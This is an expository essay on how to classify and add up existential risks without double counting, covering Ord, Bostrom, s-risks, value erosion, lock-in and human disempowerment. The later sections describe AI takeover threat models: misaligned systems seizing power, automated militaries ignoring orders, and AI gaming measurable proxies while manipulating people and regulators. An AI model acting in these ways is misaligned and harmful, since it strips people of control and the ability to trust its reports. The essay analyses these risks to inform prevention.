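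Some futures are hard to place in Ord's scheme. In Bostrom's recurrent collapse, civilization keeps falling and recovering, so it is neither gone nor intact. The world of unfeeling machines is also hard to place, because it would have no humans but Ord gives it as an example of a dystopia. Bostrom would call it a flawed realization, and Greaves would call it an extinction.

The two schemes can still give the same total. Recall the 100 invented futures used earlier for Bostrom's scheme, in which 43 end in existential catastrophe. They might divide like this, with Ord's classes in the rows and Bostrom's in the columns:

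| | Human extinction | Permanent stagnation | Flawed realization | Subsequent ruination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 12 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Unrecoverable collapse | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Unrecoverable dystopia | 0 | 3 | 18 | 1 | 22 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 20 | 3 | 43 |

Suppose an analyst takes extinction and collapse from Ord's scheme, which gives 21, and flawed realization and subsequent ruination from Bostrom's, which gives 23. The sum of 44 counts four extinctions twice and leaves out three dystopias that never reached maturity. These errors happen to nearly cancel, so the total is only one too high.

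### Three endpoints that overlap

Sienicki and Sienicki call their three outcomes endpoints: human extinction, the loss of civilizational capacity and the loss of human agency.

Extinction happens only when the last member of *Homo sapiens* is gone. A group of survivors who can no longer have children is not yet extinct, and treating it as doomed requires assumptions about biology and the remaining technology. Sienicki and Sienicki count biological extinction as existential because they assume it would also end humanity's prospects. They say an analyst who thinks successors could preserve those prospects would need to revise the classification.

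The loss of civilizational capacity has to be permanent. A collapse that lasts for centuries doesn't qualify if societies could still rebuild, even with institutions unlike today's. Failure to recover by a given date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Permanent disempowerment could happen to a large and prosperous population, or to a society that had recovered from a collapse.

Since the endpoints overlap, Sienicki and Sienicki use their *union*, the event that at least one of them occurs, for the total.

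For three events, the rule for "or" is longer than it is for two:

P(X or Y or Z) = P(X) + P(Y) + P(Z) − P(X and Y) − P(X and Z) − P(Y and Z) + P(X and Y and Z)

If a future belongs to all three classes, the first three terms count it three times, the next three subtract it three times, and the last adds it back once.

Imagine 100 equally likely futures that follow some dangerous use of AI. Humanity goes extinct in 10 of them, and these also count as losses of civilization and agency. In 5 more, survivors permanently lose the capacity for civilization, and in 2 of those 5 they also lose their agency to machines. In another 8, civilization survives but people are permanently disempowered.

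The endpoint figures are then 10 for extinction, 15 for civilization and 20 for agency, which add up to 45. The pairwise overlaps are 10, 10 and 12, and 10 futures are in all three classes. The union is 45 − 32 + 10 = 23, which matches a direct count of the futures.

Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against multiplying the probabilities of avoiding each endpoint. In this example, that would give 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.612, or about a 39 percent risk of an existential outcome instead of 23 percent. Multiplication assumes that the endpoints are independent, but here, whenever extinction occurs, the other two do as well. Even with the right formula, the estimates must all concern the same dangerous process and use consistent definitions and time limits. The paper gives no numerical estimates for the endpoints.

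### With or without a catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki also divide existential outcomes into two mutually exclusive branches, those with a civilization-scale AI-mediated catastrophe and those without one. Of the 23 existential futures in the example, perhaps 16 contain such a catastrophe, including all the extinctions and collapses. The other 7 involve gradual disempowerment.

The same underlying problem can contribute to both branches. Competition between companies might lead one to release a system that causes a disaster, and it might also push people to delegate decisions faster.

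A future can include a catastrophe that didn't cause its existential outcome. Suppose an AI system causes a global disaster, civilization fully recovers, and a century later people lose control of their institutions for unrelated reasons. This future is counted in the catastrophe branch for the arithmetic, but Sienicki and Sienicki would want a causal explanation before calling the outcome "catastrophe-mediated."

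They also point out that a safety measure can make the remaining catastrophes look less survivable. Suppose that 10 of 100 futures contain a catastrophe, and that 2 of those 10 end in an existential outcome. Better emergency planning prevents 5 of the 8 recoverable catastrophes and 1 of the 2 existential ones. Of the 4 catastrophes that remain, 1 is existential, so the chance that a catastrophe is existential rises from 20 to 25 percent, even though the overall existential risk from these catastrophes falls from 2 to 1 percent.

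### Boring apocalypses

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, approach existential risk through law and disaster studies. They criticize Bostrom's grid of scope and severity for putting all existential risks in one box without distinguishing them by source or complexity. His outcome classes, which they mention only in a note, do divide the risks in that box, but they wouldn't answer this criticism because they don't identify sources.

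Liu and colleagues propose this equation instead:

Existential risk = Hazard × Vulnerability × Exposure

A *hazard* is an external source of danger. A *vulnerability* is a weakness in human systems that makes people more likely to succumb to a hazard, and *exposure* is the contact between the two. Liu and colleagues describe a hazard as "what kills us" and a vulnerability as "how we die." An earthquake, for example, threatens a city only if the city is in an earthquake zone and its buildings or institutions can't withstand the shock.

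"Governing Boring Apocalypses" argues that researchers have concentrated too much on hazards that could end humanity on their own. Such a hazard is sufficient for an existential catastrophe but not necessary. A minor shock could bring down a civilization that is fragile enough, and some studies of past civilizations describe a slow decline with many interacting causes. The paper calls these "boring apocalypses". Some hazards would still kill everyone however well they had organized their society, such as a physics experiment that makes our part of space uninhabitable.

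Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how people come to have them:

- Some come with existing at all, such as the need for food and air.
- Some come from omission, such as the lack of a program to deflect asteroids.
- Some come from negligence, such as growing the same few varieties of staple crops everywhere, so that one engineered disease could destroy them.
- Some are intentional. Governments that keep nuclear missiles ready to launch on a warning, even though the warning systems are fallible, accept a higher risk of accidents in return for stronger deterrence.

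Liu and colleagues sort exposures much as they sort vulnerabilities, and some dangers, including supervolcanoes and nuclear weapons, appear on both lists. Supervolcanoes are an exposure that comes with living on Earth, while the lack of a warning system for them is a vulnerability by omission. Liu and colleagues also admit that the line between passive and active institutional vulnerabilities is thin.

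These repetitions are reasonable here, though they would be a problem in a partition, because a hazard, a vulnerability and an exposure can all be parts of the same risk. Suppose a new crop disease has a 10 percent chance of emerging, a 50 percent chance of then reaching the world's main staples, and a 2 percent chance of then causing civilization to collapse for good. If each of these invented probabilities is conditional on the steps before it, the risk is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent.

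Preventing the disease, growing crops it can't infect, or storing enough food to get through the shortage would each remove that entire risk. Listing the risk under all three headings makes sense because each suggests a different response. But someone who entered 0.1 percent under each heading and added them would get 0.3 percent, three times the actual risk.

### Misuse, misalignment and systemic risks

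Classifications of AI risk often mix causes in a similar way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts risks by who or what is mainly responsible. *Misuse* is when people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for instance by designing a pathogen. *Misalignment* is when an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what people intended. *Systemic risks* come from how AI becomes part of society, without anyone intending the result. For example, power might concentrate in a few hands, or people might come to depend on machines for thinking they used to do themselves.

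Grey and Segerie say these categories overlap. Misuse can cause misalignment if someone corrupts a system's training, and social pressure to release systems quickly can make misalignment worse. The paper lists competition, accidents, indifference and failures of coordination separately, as "risk amplifiers" that affect every category. It also cites an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which don't fit neatly into one category. Grey and Segerie chose their categories to explain the risks and to show where people could intervene.

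The three categories also include many risks that are not existential. Grey and Segerie classify severity separately, with three levels: harms to individuals or regions, catastrophes that affect roughly 10 percent of the world's population, and existential catastrophes. A probability for "misuse" could therefore refer to anything from a local cyberattack to human extinction, unless the forecaster also specifies the severity.

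Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, surveys many competing lists of AI risk categories. One uses malicious use, AI races, organizational risks and rogue AIs; another uses misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks; and a third distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks. Chin finds the choice of categories "fairly subjective." If a company racing its competitors neglected its safeguards and a terrorist then used its system to make a weapon, the case would fit three of the four categories in the first list.

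Chin instead proposes describing each risk along seven dimensions. These include whether someone intends the harm, whether it comes from an AI system's abilities or its failures, and whether it results from one agent or several interacting. If someone uses AI to help make a biological weapon, for example, the harm is intentional and comes from the system's abilities. The precautions depend on the kind of harm. Companies can check who their customers are to prevent intentional harm, and investigators can analyze accidents to prevent unintentional harm.

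Chin also traces scenarios from hazard to event to consequences, to find precautions specific to each one. Two risks can match on one dimension and differ on the others, so an analyst who added probabilities across dimensions would count the same scenarios repeatedly.

### Risks of astronomical suffering

A *suffering risk*, or *s-risk*, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. A 2017 definition requires the suffering to vastly exceed all the suffering on Earth so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies s-risks, later replaced this with suffering in "cosmically significant amounts," relative to the suffering people should expect in the future. In a comment on *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, Lukas Gloor, who used to work there, explains that the 2017 definition could include a galaxy-wide utopia where people still had occasional headaches.

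The essay argues that s-risks are neither entirely separate from existential risks nor a subset of them. LessWrong's entry *Risks of astronomical suffering* makes a related point about extinction, with examples that either do or don't involve great suffering. Combining their examples gives:

| | With astronomical suffering | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | An AI system kills everyone and then simulates many suffering alien civilizations | An AI system kills everyone |
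| Another existential catastrophe | A stable global tyranny keeps billions of people in slavery-like conditions for many generations | An AI system keeps people as pets, limiting their growth without making them suffer greatly |
| No existential catastrophe | Suffering fills a quarter of the universe and happiness fills the rest | Humanity flourishes and realizes most of its potential |

The bottom-left case is the most disputed. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that this outcome could count as humanity's full potential only if the happiness and other good things outweighed the suffering. Someone who gives strong priority to preventing suffering would call it an existential catastrophe. On a sufficiently strong version of that view, all s-risks would be existential risks, and the cell would be empty.

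Grey and Segerie treat s-risks as a special class of existential risks without discussing this case. The LessWrong entry suggests that all s-risks are arguably risks of "fates worse than death," because a universe full of severe suffering would probably be worse than extinction. That is plausible for a universe containing only suffering, but much less so for one that is three-quarters happy.

Ordinary extinction could also move to the left-hand column. The *Venn diagrams* essay speculates that human extinction might be a suffering catastrophe if vast numbers of beings are suffering elsewhere in the universe and humans could eventually have helped them.

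Adding an s-risk figure to Ord's list as a fourth class would therefore double count futures that are both existential and suffering catastrophes.

### Choosing a scheme for the job

To calculate a total probability, an analyst must either divide outcomes into classes that don't overlap or take the union of classes that do. Outcome classes work well for this once someone has settled the borderline cases. But they give little guidance on prevention, because a government that knows only that a future ends in extinction can't tell whether to change its nuclear command system, regulate AI or store more food.

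For that purpose, leaving out a way to prevent a catastrophe is worse than listing the same catastrophe twice. If a list put the earlier false-alarm story only under nuclear war, its readers might never think about limiting how much military command is delegated to machines.

In Fitch's interview, Ord says that researchers often divide existential risks into silos such as asteroids, pandemics and AI, although some factors make several of these risks worse. He guesses that ruling out great-power war would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk over the coming century. Great-power war belongs on a list like this, but many of the catastrophes in that tenth would already be under headings such as nuclear weapons and AI, so adding a separate 10 percent share for it would count them again.

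A suffering class is also useful because a quick extinction and an eternity of torture count equally towards a total for existential risk. Someone deciding which to prevent first would probably care about the difference.

An analyst can combine these approaches by putting each future in exactly one outcome class and attaching as many labels for causes, vulnerabilities and suffering as apply. The analyst adds up only the outcome classes, so a future with five labels still counts once.

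## Gradual erosion of values

Value erosion is the gradual loss of all or nearly all that is worth valuing in the future. It can happen in a rich and technically advanced society without war or collapse, and in most accounts competition drives it. It counts as an existential catastrophe only if the loss is large, permanent, and a loss by some defensible standard, and the last condition is the hardest to settle.

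### Changed values and thwarted values

"Gradual erosion of values" covers two processes. In one, values change for the worse, either because people change their minds or because people with other values replace them. In the other, people keep their values, but competition stops them from acting on those values. For example, a company whose staff all care about privacy may still sell its customers' data if its rivals do so and it would otherwise go bankrupt.

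The two processes differ in what would happen if the competition ended. If competition had only thwarted the staff's values, they would stop selling the data, but if their values had changed, they would no longer see anything wrong with selling it. The first process can lead to the second, since a company that has sold data for thirty years will tend to hire people who don't mind.

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* makes a similar division. It calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Competition might settle into a stable pattern that no one can leave without losing out. Or it might change what people value before they get a chance to choose, so that even a government that later ended the competition would choose differently than its ancestors would have.

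Assadi uses farming as a historical example. Farmers got more food from the same land than foragers did, so they could support larger populations and usually won fights over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. Most people would probably have rejected the change if they could have decided together, but nobody in the Stone Age could organize such a decision.

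### How selection removes a costly trait

Bostrom thinks evolutionary competition is the whimper in his 2002 paper that people should take seriously now. An appendix sets out the argument in eleven steps, which he calls a suggestive narrative and not a proof. His 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution* also discusses the idea.

Human evolution is slow mainly because people take at least about fifteen years to reproduce. Uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly. They could also predict which traits would prevail and modify themselves to have those traits, without waiting for competitors to displace them.

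Competition might favor traits that nobody values. Bostrom uses "hobbyists" for agents who spend some of their resources on things they enjoy that give them no competitive advantage. Agents who spend everything on productive work would have an edge over them. Play presumably evolved in humans and other primates because it was useful, but the useful activities of the future may not be enjoyable, or even conscious.

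A small disadvantage is enough. Suppose that hobbyists start with 99 of the world's 100 units of resources and increase them by 2 percent a year, while full-time workers start with 1 unit and increase it by 3 percent. After *t* years, the ratio of the hobbyists' resources to the workers' is 99 × (1.02 / 1.03)^t. These invented figures give:

| Year | Hobbyists' units | Workers' units | Hobbyists' share |
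|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 471 | 1.1 million | 1.1 million | 50% |
| 942 | 12.5 billion | 1.24 trillion | 1% |

No hobbyist has changed their mind, and the hobbyists have become richer every year. Bostrom calls this being outcompeted in a relative sense, and says that whether it is a whimper depends on how much potential is lost. If resources were unlimited, the workers' growth would take nothing from the hobbyists. But if the resources within reach run out in year 942, the hobbyists end up with 1 percent of them. Without the workers, they would have claimed all of them about 230 years later. If nothing the workers do has any value, almost 99 percent of the possible value is lost.

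This assumes that the workers respect the hobbyists' property. Bostrom thinks that would require nearly perfect enforcement, possibly over cosmic distances, and that without it the hobbyists could die out. The time needed depends on how fast the competitors reproduce. The process would last about 14,000 years if each of the 942 steps took fifteen years, but only about 18 years if each took a week.

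A race to colonize space could have the same result. Selection would favor colonists who use everything they have to send out more colonists. Assadi compares their other goals to the feet of whales, which disappeared once they had no use.

Bostrom proposes changing what selection favors, for example by taxing the workers. In the example, a tax that cut their growth to 2 percent would keep the shares unchanged. But any region that refused to impose the tax would keep growing at 3 percent and eventually dominate the rest. Bostrom therefore thinks a singleton may be the only way to avoid this kind of whimper, though it could be a democratic world government with many independent groups inside it.

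### Trading values for an advantage

The term "value erosion" comes from Allan Dafoe. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2020) starts with companies or countries racing to build advanced AI, each with an incentive to cut corners on safety for fear of losing. Dafoe then extends the argument to any human value that conflicts with competitive performance. Once one competitor gives up the value and gains an advantage, the others have to follow or fall behind. If they all follow, the value is lost and no one keeps the advantage.

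In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, Dafoe says that technology "merely opens the door" to new ways of living, and that military and economic competition forces people to adopt them. This kind of erosion can happen without anyone being malicious or careless and, at least at first, without anyone's values changing.

Dafoe's present-day examples are privacy, relative equality and competitive markets. Dafoe (2022), a handbook chapter titled *AI Governance*, adds an example from Mark Zuckerberg's prepared notes for a hearing in Congress. He planned to say, if anyone suggested breaking up Facebook, that doing so would strengthen Chinese companies.

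A common objection is that technology and competition have coincided with long-term improvements in human life. Dafoe replies that life did not obviously improve after the invention of farming, and that it improved after the Industrial Revolution possibly because machines made human labor more productive and governments needed educated and supportive citizens. If AI replaces most human labor and governments can manage without their citizens' support, that reason for treating people well will weaken.

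Assadi gives two more reasons not to rely on recent history. Most people now live well above subsistence, so they can pursue things that bring no competitive advantage. And technology has changed so quickly that selection has had little time to favor the institutions best suited to each stage. If growth and invention eventually slow, both protections could disappear. For now, competition is weak enough for many disadvantageous practices to survive. Assadi's example is that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer.

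### Whether the loss is large

Dafoe's examples show how erosion works, but they don't show that it could destroy most of humanity's potential. A world without privacy might be much worse than today's and still allow humanity to achieve most of its potential.

Assadi argues that the loss could be large because competitive success and moral goodness are different properties. They may be correlated, since the present world came largely from evolution and contains many good things, but it would be strange if they matched perfectly. If the best possible future is many times better than a merely good one, even a partial mismatch could mean losing most of the value.

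The size of the loss also depends on what the winners' lives are like. Assadi mentions that digital minds might evolve to take more joy in their work, or to be more afraid of doing it badly. In the earlier example, if the workers' use of each unit is half as valuable as the hobbyists', the world in year 942 still has about half the possible value. That would be a terrible loss, but it's debatable whether humanity would have lost *most* of its potential. If the workers have no conscious experience, the loss is close to 99 percent.

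### Whether it is permanent

Farming remained dominant for thousands of years until industry transformed it. Assadi suggests that a harmful pattern could last indefinitely if technology stopped advancing, because no later revolution would change what was advantageous.

Changes in values can also reverse. In an exchange that Lantz presents in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the economist Robin Hanson says that wealth has removed some of the pressures that made people adopt farmers' values, and that people are partly returning to foragers' values. This suggests that some changes in values last only as long as the pressures that caused them.

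Assadi identifies three conditions that could stop the competition. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but harmful. Separate powers could coordinate well enough to do the same. Or defense could become so much easier than attack that groups could safely ignore their rivals, as people on remote islands did before ships could reach them. If at least one of these is necessary, then:

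P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

With invented probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, the minimum is 21 percent. This is the probability of any future that nobody chose, including good ones. If a third of these futures permanently lost most of their value, the minimum for existential erosion would be 7 percent. The calculation also assumes that humanity survives long enough to compete. If there is a 10 percent chance that it doesn't, the minimum falls to 6.3 percent, and only this lower figure can be added to the probability of extinction.

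Bostrom thinks such an evolutionary process could be very hard to stop once under way, so preventing it might be the only feasible protection. Dafoe is less sure, since slow erosion may be easier to notice and manage collectively than a sudden disaster, though people may also pay too little attention to it until it's too late. A permanent loss is more plausible if people's values have changed than if competition has only thwarted them, because people who no longer miss what they have lost won't try to recover it.

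### Whose standard counts

An evolutionary future isn't necessarily a catastrophe, even if nobody would have chosen it. Foragers would probably have rejected farming, but farming led to cities, writing and medicine, and many people today are glad of the result.

Using today's values as the standard has a similar problem. If erosion means any movement away from present values, moral progress counts as erosion too. An aristocrat in 1700, for example, might have regarded the decline of inherited rank as an erosion of values.

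Letting future beings judge for themselves would be no better, because agents that care only about reproducing would be satisfied with a universe full of their copies. A more defensible standard is what people would value after learning more and thinking carefully. Assadi leaves open the possibility that people's values would not converge under this idealization, either because people start from different values or because there are several reasonable ways to idealize them.

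The answer matters little in some cases, such as a universe of busy machines that feel nothing, which would be bad by nearly any plausible standard. It does matter for cases like the earlier one of happy digital minds without art or friendship.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson thinks large changes in values between generations are normal. In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a paper about superhuman AI, he writes that change is speeding up while people live at least as long as before, so each person sees more change in a lifetime. Older generations increasingly overlap with younger and more powerful ones whose values they dislike. On this view, fear of AI is partly a familiar conflict between generations.

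In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), Hanson argues that the reasoning behind this fear applies too widely. He is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. As Hanson paraphrases them, we can predict little about what a mind will want in new circumstances from the process that shaped it, and few possible minds are happy or embody anything of value. Hanson points out that the same reasoning would apply to any descendants who had changed enough, including human ones. If we divide future beings into a small "us" and a much larger "them," the reasoning implies that they will kill us and that we should prevent them from existing.

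He rejects that conclusion and doubts the premises. He thinks joy is probably common and training reveals at least something about what a mind will want. People might also keep influencing their successors for a long time by rewarding good behavior.

One reply is that AI could change much faster than humans. Hanson answers that culture also changes quickly, and that the speed of change in clock time matters less than its speed relative to the events the creatures experience. Another reply is that biology limits how far human values can move, while AI systems need not share those limits. Hanson thinks culture makes people quite pliable. This is partly an empirical question, and neither side has settled it.

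Joe Carlsmith's essay *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* reconstructs Hanson's view as the claim that AI systems are no more likely than future humans to kill people and seize their property, and no more likely to have values that would make the future nearly worthless. If either part of that claim is false, fearing AI more than future humans isn't just prejudice.

Even if Hanson is right about both, it doesn't follow that large changes in values are safe. Someone who learned that the values of human descendants would drift as far as those of AI systems might reasonably worry about both kinds of drift.

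Readers of a 2026 repost of Hanson's essay also disagreed about how predictable values are. Falk Lieder argued that a taste for ice cream was foreseeable, because evolution gives animals rough detectors for useful things, and new products can trigger them. Erich Grunewald replied that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism this way. Vasco Grilo quoted an argument by Maarten Boudry that AI systems are like dogs, because people decide which ones reproduce and select for friendliness. That is a good reason to expect friendly products while people remain in control, but AI companies also compete with each other. A company that selected for friendliness at the expense of performance could lose to one that didn't, which is Dafoe's original worry.

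Hanson's objection works best against the claim that unpredictable change is almost certain to be bad. Bostrom and Dafoe claim instead that competition pushes values in a particular direction. Hanson largely agrees about the direction. In Lantz's article, Hanson's most confident prediction is that our descendants will be adapted to their circumstances. But he disputes whether people should mind.

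In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson argues that people with secure property rights and modest savings could have many surviving descendants, whatever everyone else valued. This might protect the hobbyists' last 1 percent in the earlier example, but it wouldn't improve the other 99 percent. Lantz presents a reply from a woman named Katja, who separates tastes from values about the world. She wouldn't mind coming to like different foods, but she wants people to keep having food they enjoy. Someone with values about the world cares what happens on other people's property.

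Hanson thinks some drift is harmful. On the podcast The Trajectory, he warns that humanity is losing its ability to adapt and that a more adaptive successor will probably replace today's world order. Dafoe, by contrast, fears that whatever is most adaptive will win at the expense of what is good.

### Erosion and lock-in

In a *value lock-in*, values become practically impossible to change. Grey and Segerie list this among the systemic risks of AI and describe the danger as freezing present moral and political views before humanity has had time to develop better ones. Values can also erode, by changing too much or losing their influence. Either erosion or a premature lock-in could leave a civilization that never achieves most of the good it could have.

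Some protections against erosion make lock-in easier. Assadi suggests that AI systems running a civilization could preserve its values indefinitely, because they wouldn't age, could correct errors in stored information, and could be reset if their goals drifted. This would count as humanity choosing its future even if only one group had picked the goals. If that group chose badly, the same technology would preserve the mistake. Dafoe warns that attempts to end the rivalry between great powers could lead to global totalitarianism.

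Freezing values does not guarantee that they will last, either. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson argues that preventing change would require a strong government over the whole civilization. He thinks such a civilization might slowly decay while keeping its old values, and that this approach would work only until the civilization met expanding aliens.

A single history can include both erosion and lock-in, in either order. Dafoe's definition of value erosion, for example, ends with competitors that "lock-in bad values." A list with separate entries for the two needs a rule for these mixed cases. One workable rule is to classify the future by what finally keeps the lost value out of reach. It counts as lock-in if an institution or technology deliberately prevents values from changing, and as erosion otherwise.

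| History of a future that loses most of its value | Class |
|---|---|
| Competition continues forever and hobbyists nearly disappear | Erosion |
| A world government permanently enforces today's values | Lock-in |
| Values drift for centuries, then a government permanently enforces the result | Lock-in |
| A government freezes values, weakens, and loses to more ruthless rivals | Erosion |
| Values drift until nobody wants the old ones back | Erosion |

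The rule leaves out some of the causes. In the third history, drift made the values bad and the government only made them permanent, so an analyst interested in prevention should record both. Bostrom's 2013 scheme often avoids the problem because erosion and lock-in can both count as flawed realizations.

Suppose that 5 of 100 equally likely futures involve ruinous erosion and 4 involve ruinous lock-in, with 3 futures in both groups because values erode before they are locked in. Under the rule, those 3 count only as lock-in, which leaves 2 futures under erosion and 4 under lock-in, for a total of 6.

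## Loss of human agency and its overlap with the other classes

Permanent disempowerment is the irreversible loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future. It differs from value erosion because people can stay in control while their values decay, or lose control of a world that still contains most of what they value. But the same competition can cause both, and a disempowered humanity can also die out. Separate figures for agency loss, value erosion and extinction are therefore likely to include some of the same futures.

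### What people would have to lose

Agency, as Sienicki and Sienicki use the term, requires working institutions through which people can challenge important decisions, change the goals that AI systems pursue, and revise the rules for using those systems. People can have it without supervising every machine or understanding all the infrastructure around them. An airline passenger who doesn't know how to fly a plane still has this kind of agency if she and other voters can change the rules of aviation. A parliament has lost it if its votes no longer affect anything, even if it keeps its formal authority.

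Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish how much influence people have at a given time from how likely they are to lose it permanently. Generals who let automated weapons run a battle may have almost no influence for an hour and full control the next day. People might also have plenty of influence today but be on course to lose it permanently within fifty years.

Some authors use "disempowerment" more broadly. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and gives extinction as an example of disempowerment. A probability of disempowerment in Dung's sense already includes extinction, so adding a separate probability of extinction would count it twice. An analyst can add the two only if the disempowerment figure is limited to outcomes in which humans survive.

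### Takeover by machines and by people

In a sudden takeover, AI systems seize power from people. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt counts an outcome as a takeover only if misaligned systems end up with effectively all the power of civilizations originating on Earth. The systems must be acting egregiously against their developer's intentions, and no other group of people can be controlling them. Greenblatt also excludes power that AI systems acquire by trading with people, as long as they largely keep their side of the deals. A slow and lawful transfer of everything people own would therefore not count as a takeover.

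A takeover need not involve much violence. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, imagines that armies, police forces and government offices gradually become so automated that human control depends on a complicated system. A military leader then issues an order and the system does not carry it out. The leaders panic and try to respond, but their response depends on the same kind of machinery, and by then it may be too late.

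A small group of people could also seize power using AI systems that do exactly what the group asks. Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. A group with AI systems in all of these roles would need hardly anyone else. Almost everyone would lose their influence, but this wouldn't be a takeover by Greenblatt's definition, because people would control the AI systems.

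Grey and Segerie's list of systemic risks includes concentration of power, mass unemployment and value lock-in, so it mixes intermediate steps with final outcomes. Mass unemployment might help a small group gain power, and that group might then lock in its values, so a single future could fall under all three entries.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose agency without anyone seizing power. Institutions look after people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas. If AI systems take over these roles, institutions lose a reason to serve people, and people lose their means of pressuring them to do so.

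The process begins in the economy. As AI systems become better than human experts in one field after another, companies replace their workers. Next they replace their managers, since a company that waits for human approval loses business to one that doesn't. People earn a smaller share of income, so their spending has less effect on what the economy produces. In Chin's model of this scenario, people eventually can't earn enough to meet their basic needs. Chin concludes that much of the protection would have to come at the later stages, by managing how AI enters society and making sure people are provided for.

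Culture changes at the same time. People have usually been the only carriers of ideas, so an idea that ruined everyone who believed it tended to disappear with its believers. If machines produce and spread most stories, arguments and jokes, ideas can spread without being good for people or even interesting to them. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, warns in an interview with Rob Wiblin that culture could become an independent replicator and drift in directions that harm humans.

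The last of the three is the state, which can manage without its citizens' cooperation if it gets its revenue from automated companies and its security from automated police. According to Jedlička's summary in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Kulveit and colleagues expect the result to be a bureaucracy that AI systems run effectively but without democratic participation.

Each loss makes the others harder to repair. Voters who want to tax automated companies have to persuade a government that depends on those companies, through media that AI systems largely write. Unless something interrupts the process, people eventually lose any realistic way of reversing it, even though they may still vote in elections and own shares.

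Christiano's essay is a forerunner of this account. The first of its two stories starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that people care about. For instance, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade someone than to help them work out what is true. Machine learning widens this gap because a system can try a huge number of strategies and keep those that improve the measurement.

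At first people notice the problems and choose better measurements. If a police force lowers reported crime by ignoring complaints, people can tell it to survey residents instead. But as society becomes more complicated, people need AI systems to find the problems for them, and those systems are also pursuing something measurable. Police forces end up creating a false sense of security, and companies profit by manipulating customers and regulators. People do get richer for a while, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper."

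Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. In their scenario, society drifts toward disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas past technologies have provoked strikes, political movements and new laws. Jedlička thinks that people's expectations about AI could cause major conflict even before the most advanced systems arrive, and that this conflict could slow, redirect or reverse the drift.

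Christiano's story does include populist campaigns for reform, but they are mostly badly aimed, and countries that really slow down soon fall behind economically and militarily. So resistance would have to spread to most of the leading countries to make much difference. Jedlička's objection is a good reason to consider the gradual route less likely than its smooth description might suggest, but it doesn't make permanent disempowerment a less distinct outcome.

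### Decisive and accumulative pathways

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) divides the routes to catastrophe differently. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, abrupt, large-scale events cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. A standard example is a superintelligent system that takes over the world's resources to make paperclips. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

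Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fake videos have made it hard to believe anything, governments watch everyone, and household devices have many security flaws. None of these problems is existential on its own. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation have left them too suspicious of one another to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover.

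In the decisive pathway, one system causes the trouble and its influence quickly reaches almost everywhere, whereas in the accumulative pathway, many systems cause local problems that spread through particular parts of society and make each other worse. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations have collapsed without ruining humanity for good, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected. This interconnection explains how a collapse could become global, but not why survivors would be unable to rebuild, which is what would make the collapse existential.

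The decisive and accumulative hypotheses both describe how a catastrophe comes about, and either pathway can lead to the permanent ruin of civilization. Adding them to a list of outcomes would therefore count the same futures twice. Suppose that, out of 100 equally likely futures, AI causes extinction in 6, permanent collapse in 3, and the permanent disempowerment of survivors in 4, for a total of 13 catastrophes. Suppose also that 8 of the 13 happen by a decisive pathway, 3 by an accumulative one, and 2 by a gradual loss of influence that never involves a collapse. An analyst who added "accumulative risk" as a fourth class alongside the three outcomes would count the 3 accumulative catastrophes twice and get a total of 16.

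Those last two futures show that gradual disempowerment differs from accumulative risk, although people often discuss them together. Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway needs a triggering event and ends with civilization in ruins, whereas the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe needs no trigger and can end with civilization running smoothly for the benefit of something other than people. Chin combines the two by defining gradual loss of control as a build-up of disruptions that ends in a critical event, but using the automated economy as the example.

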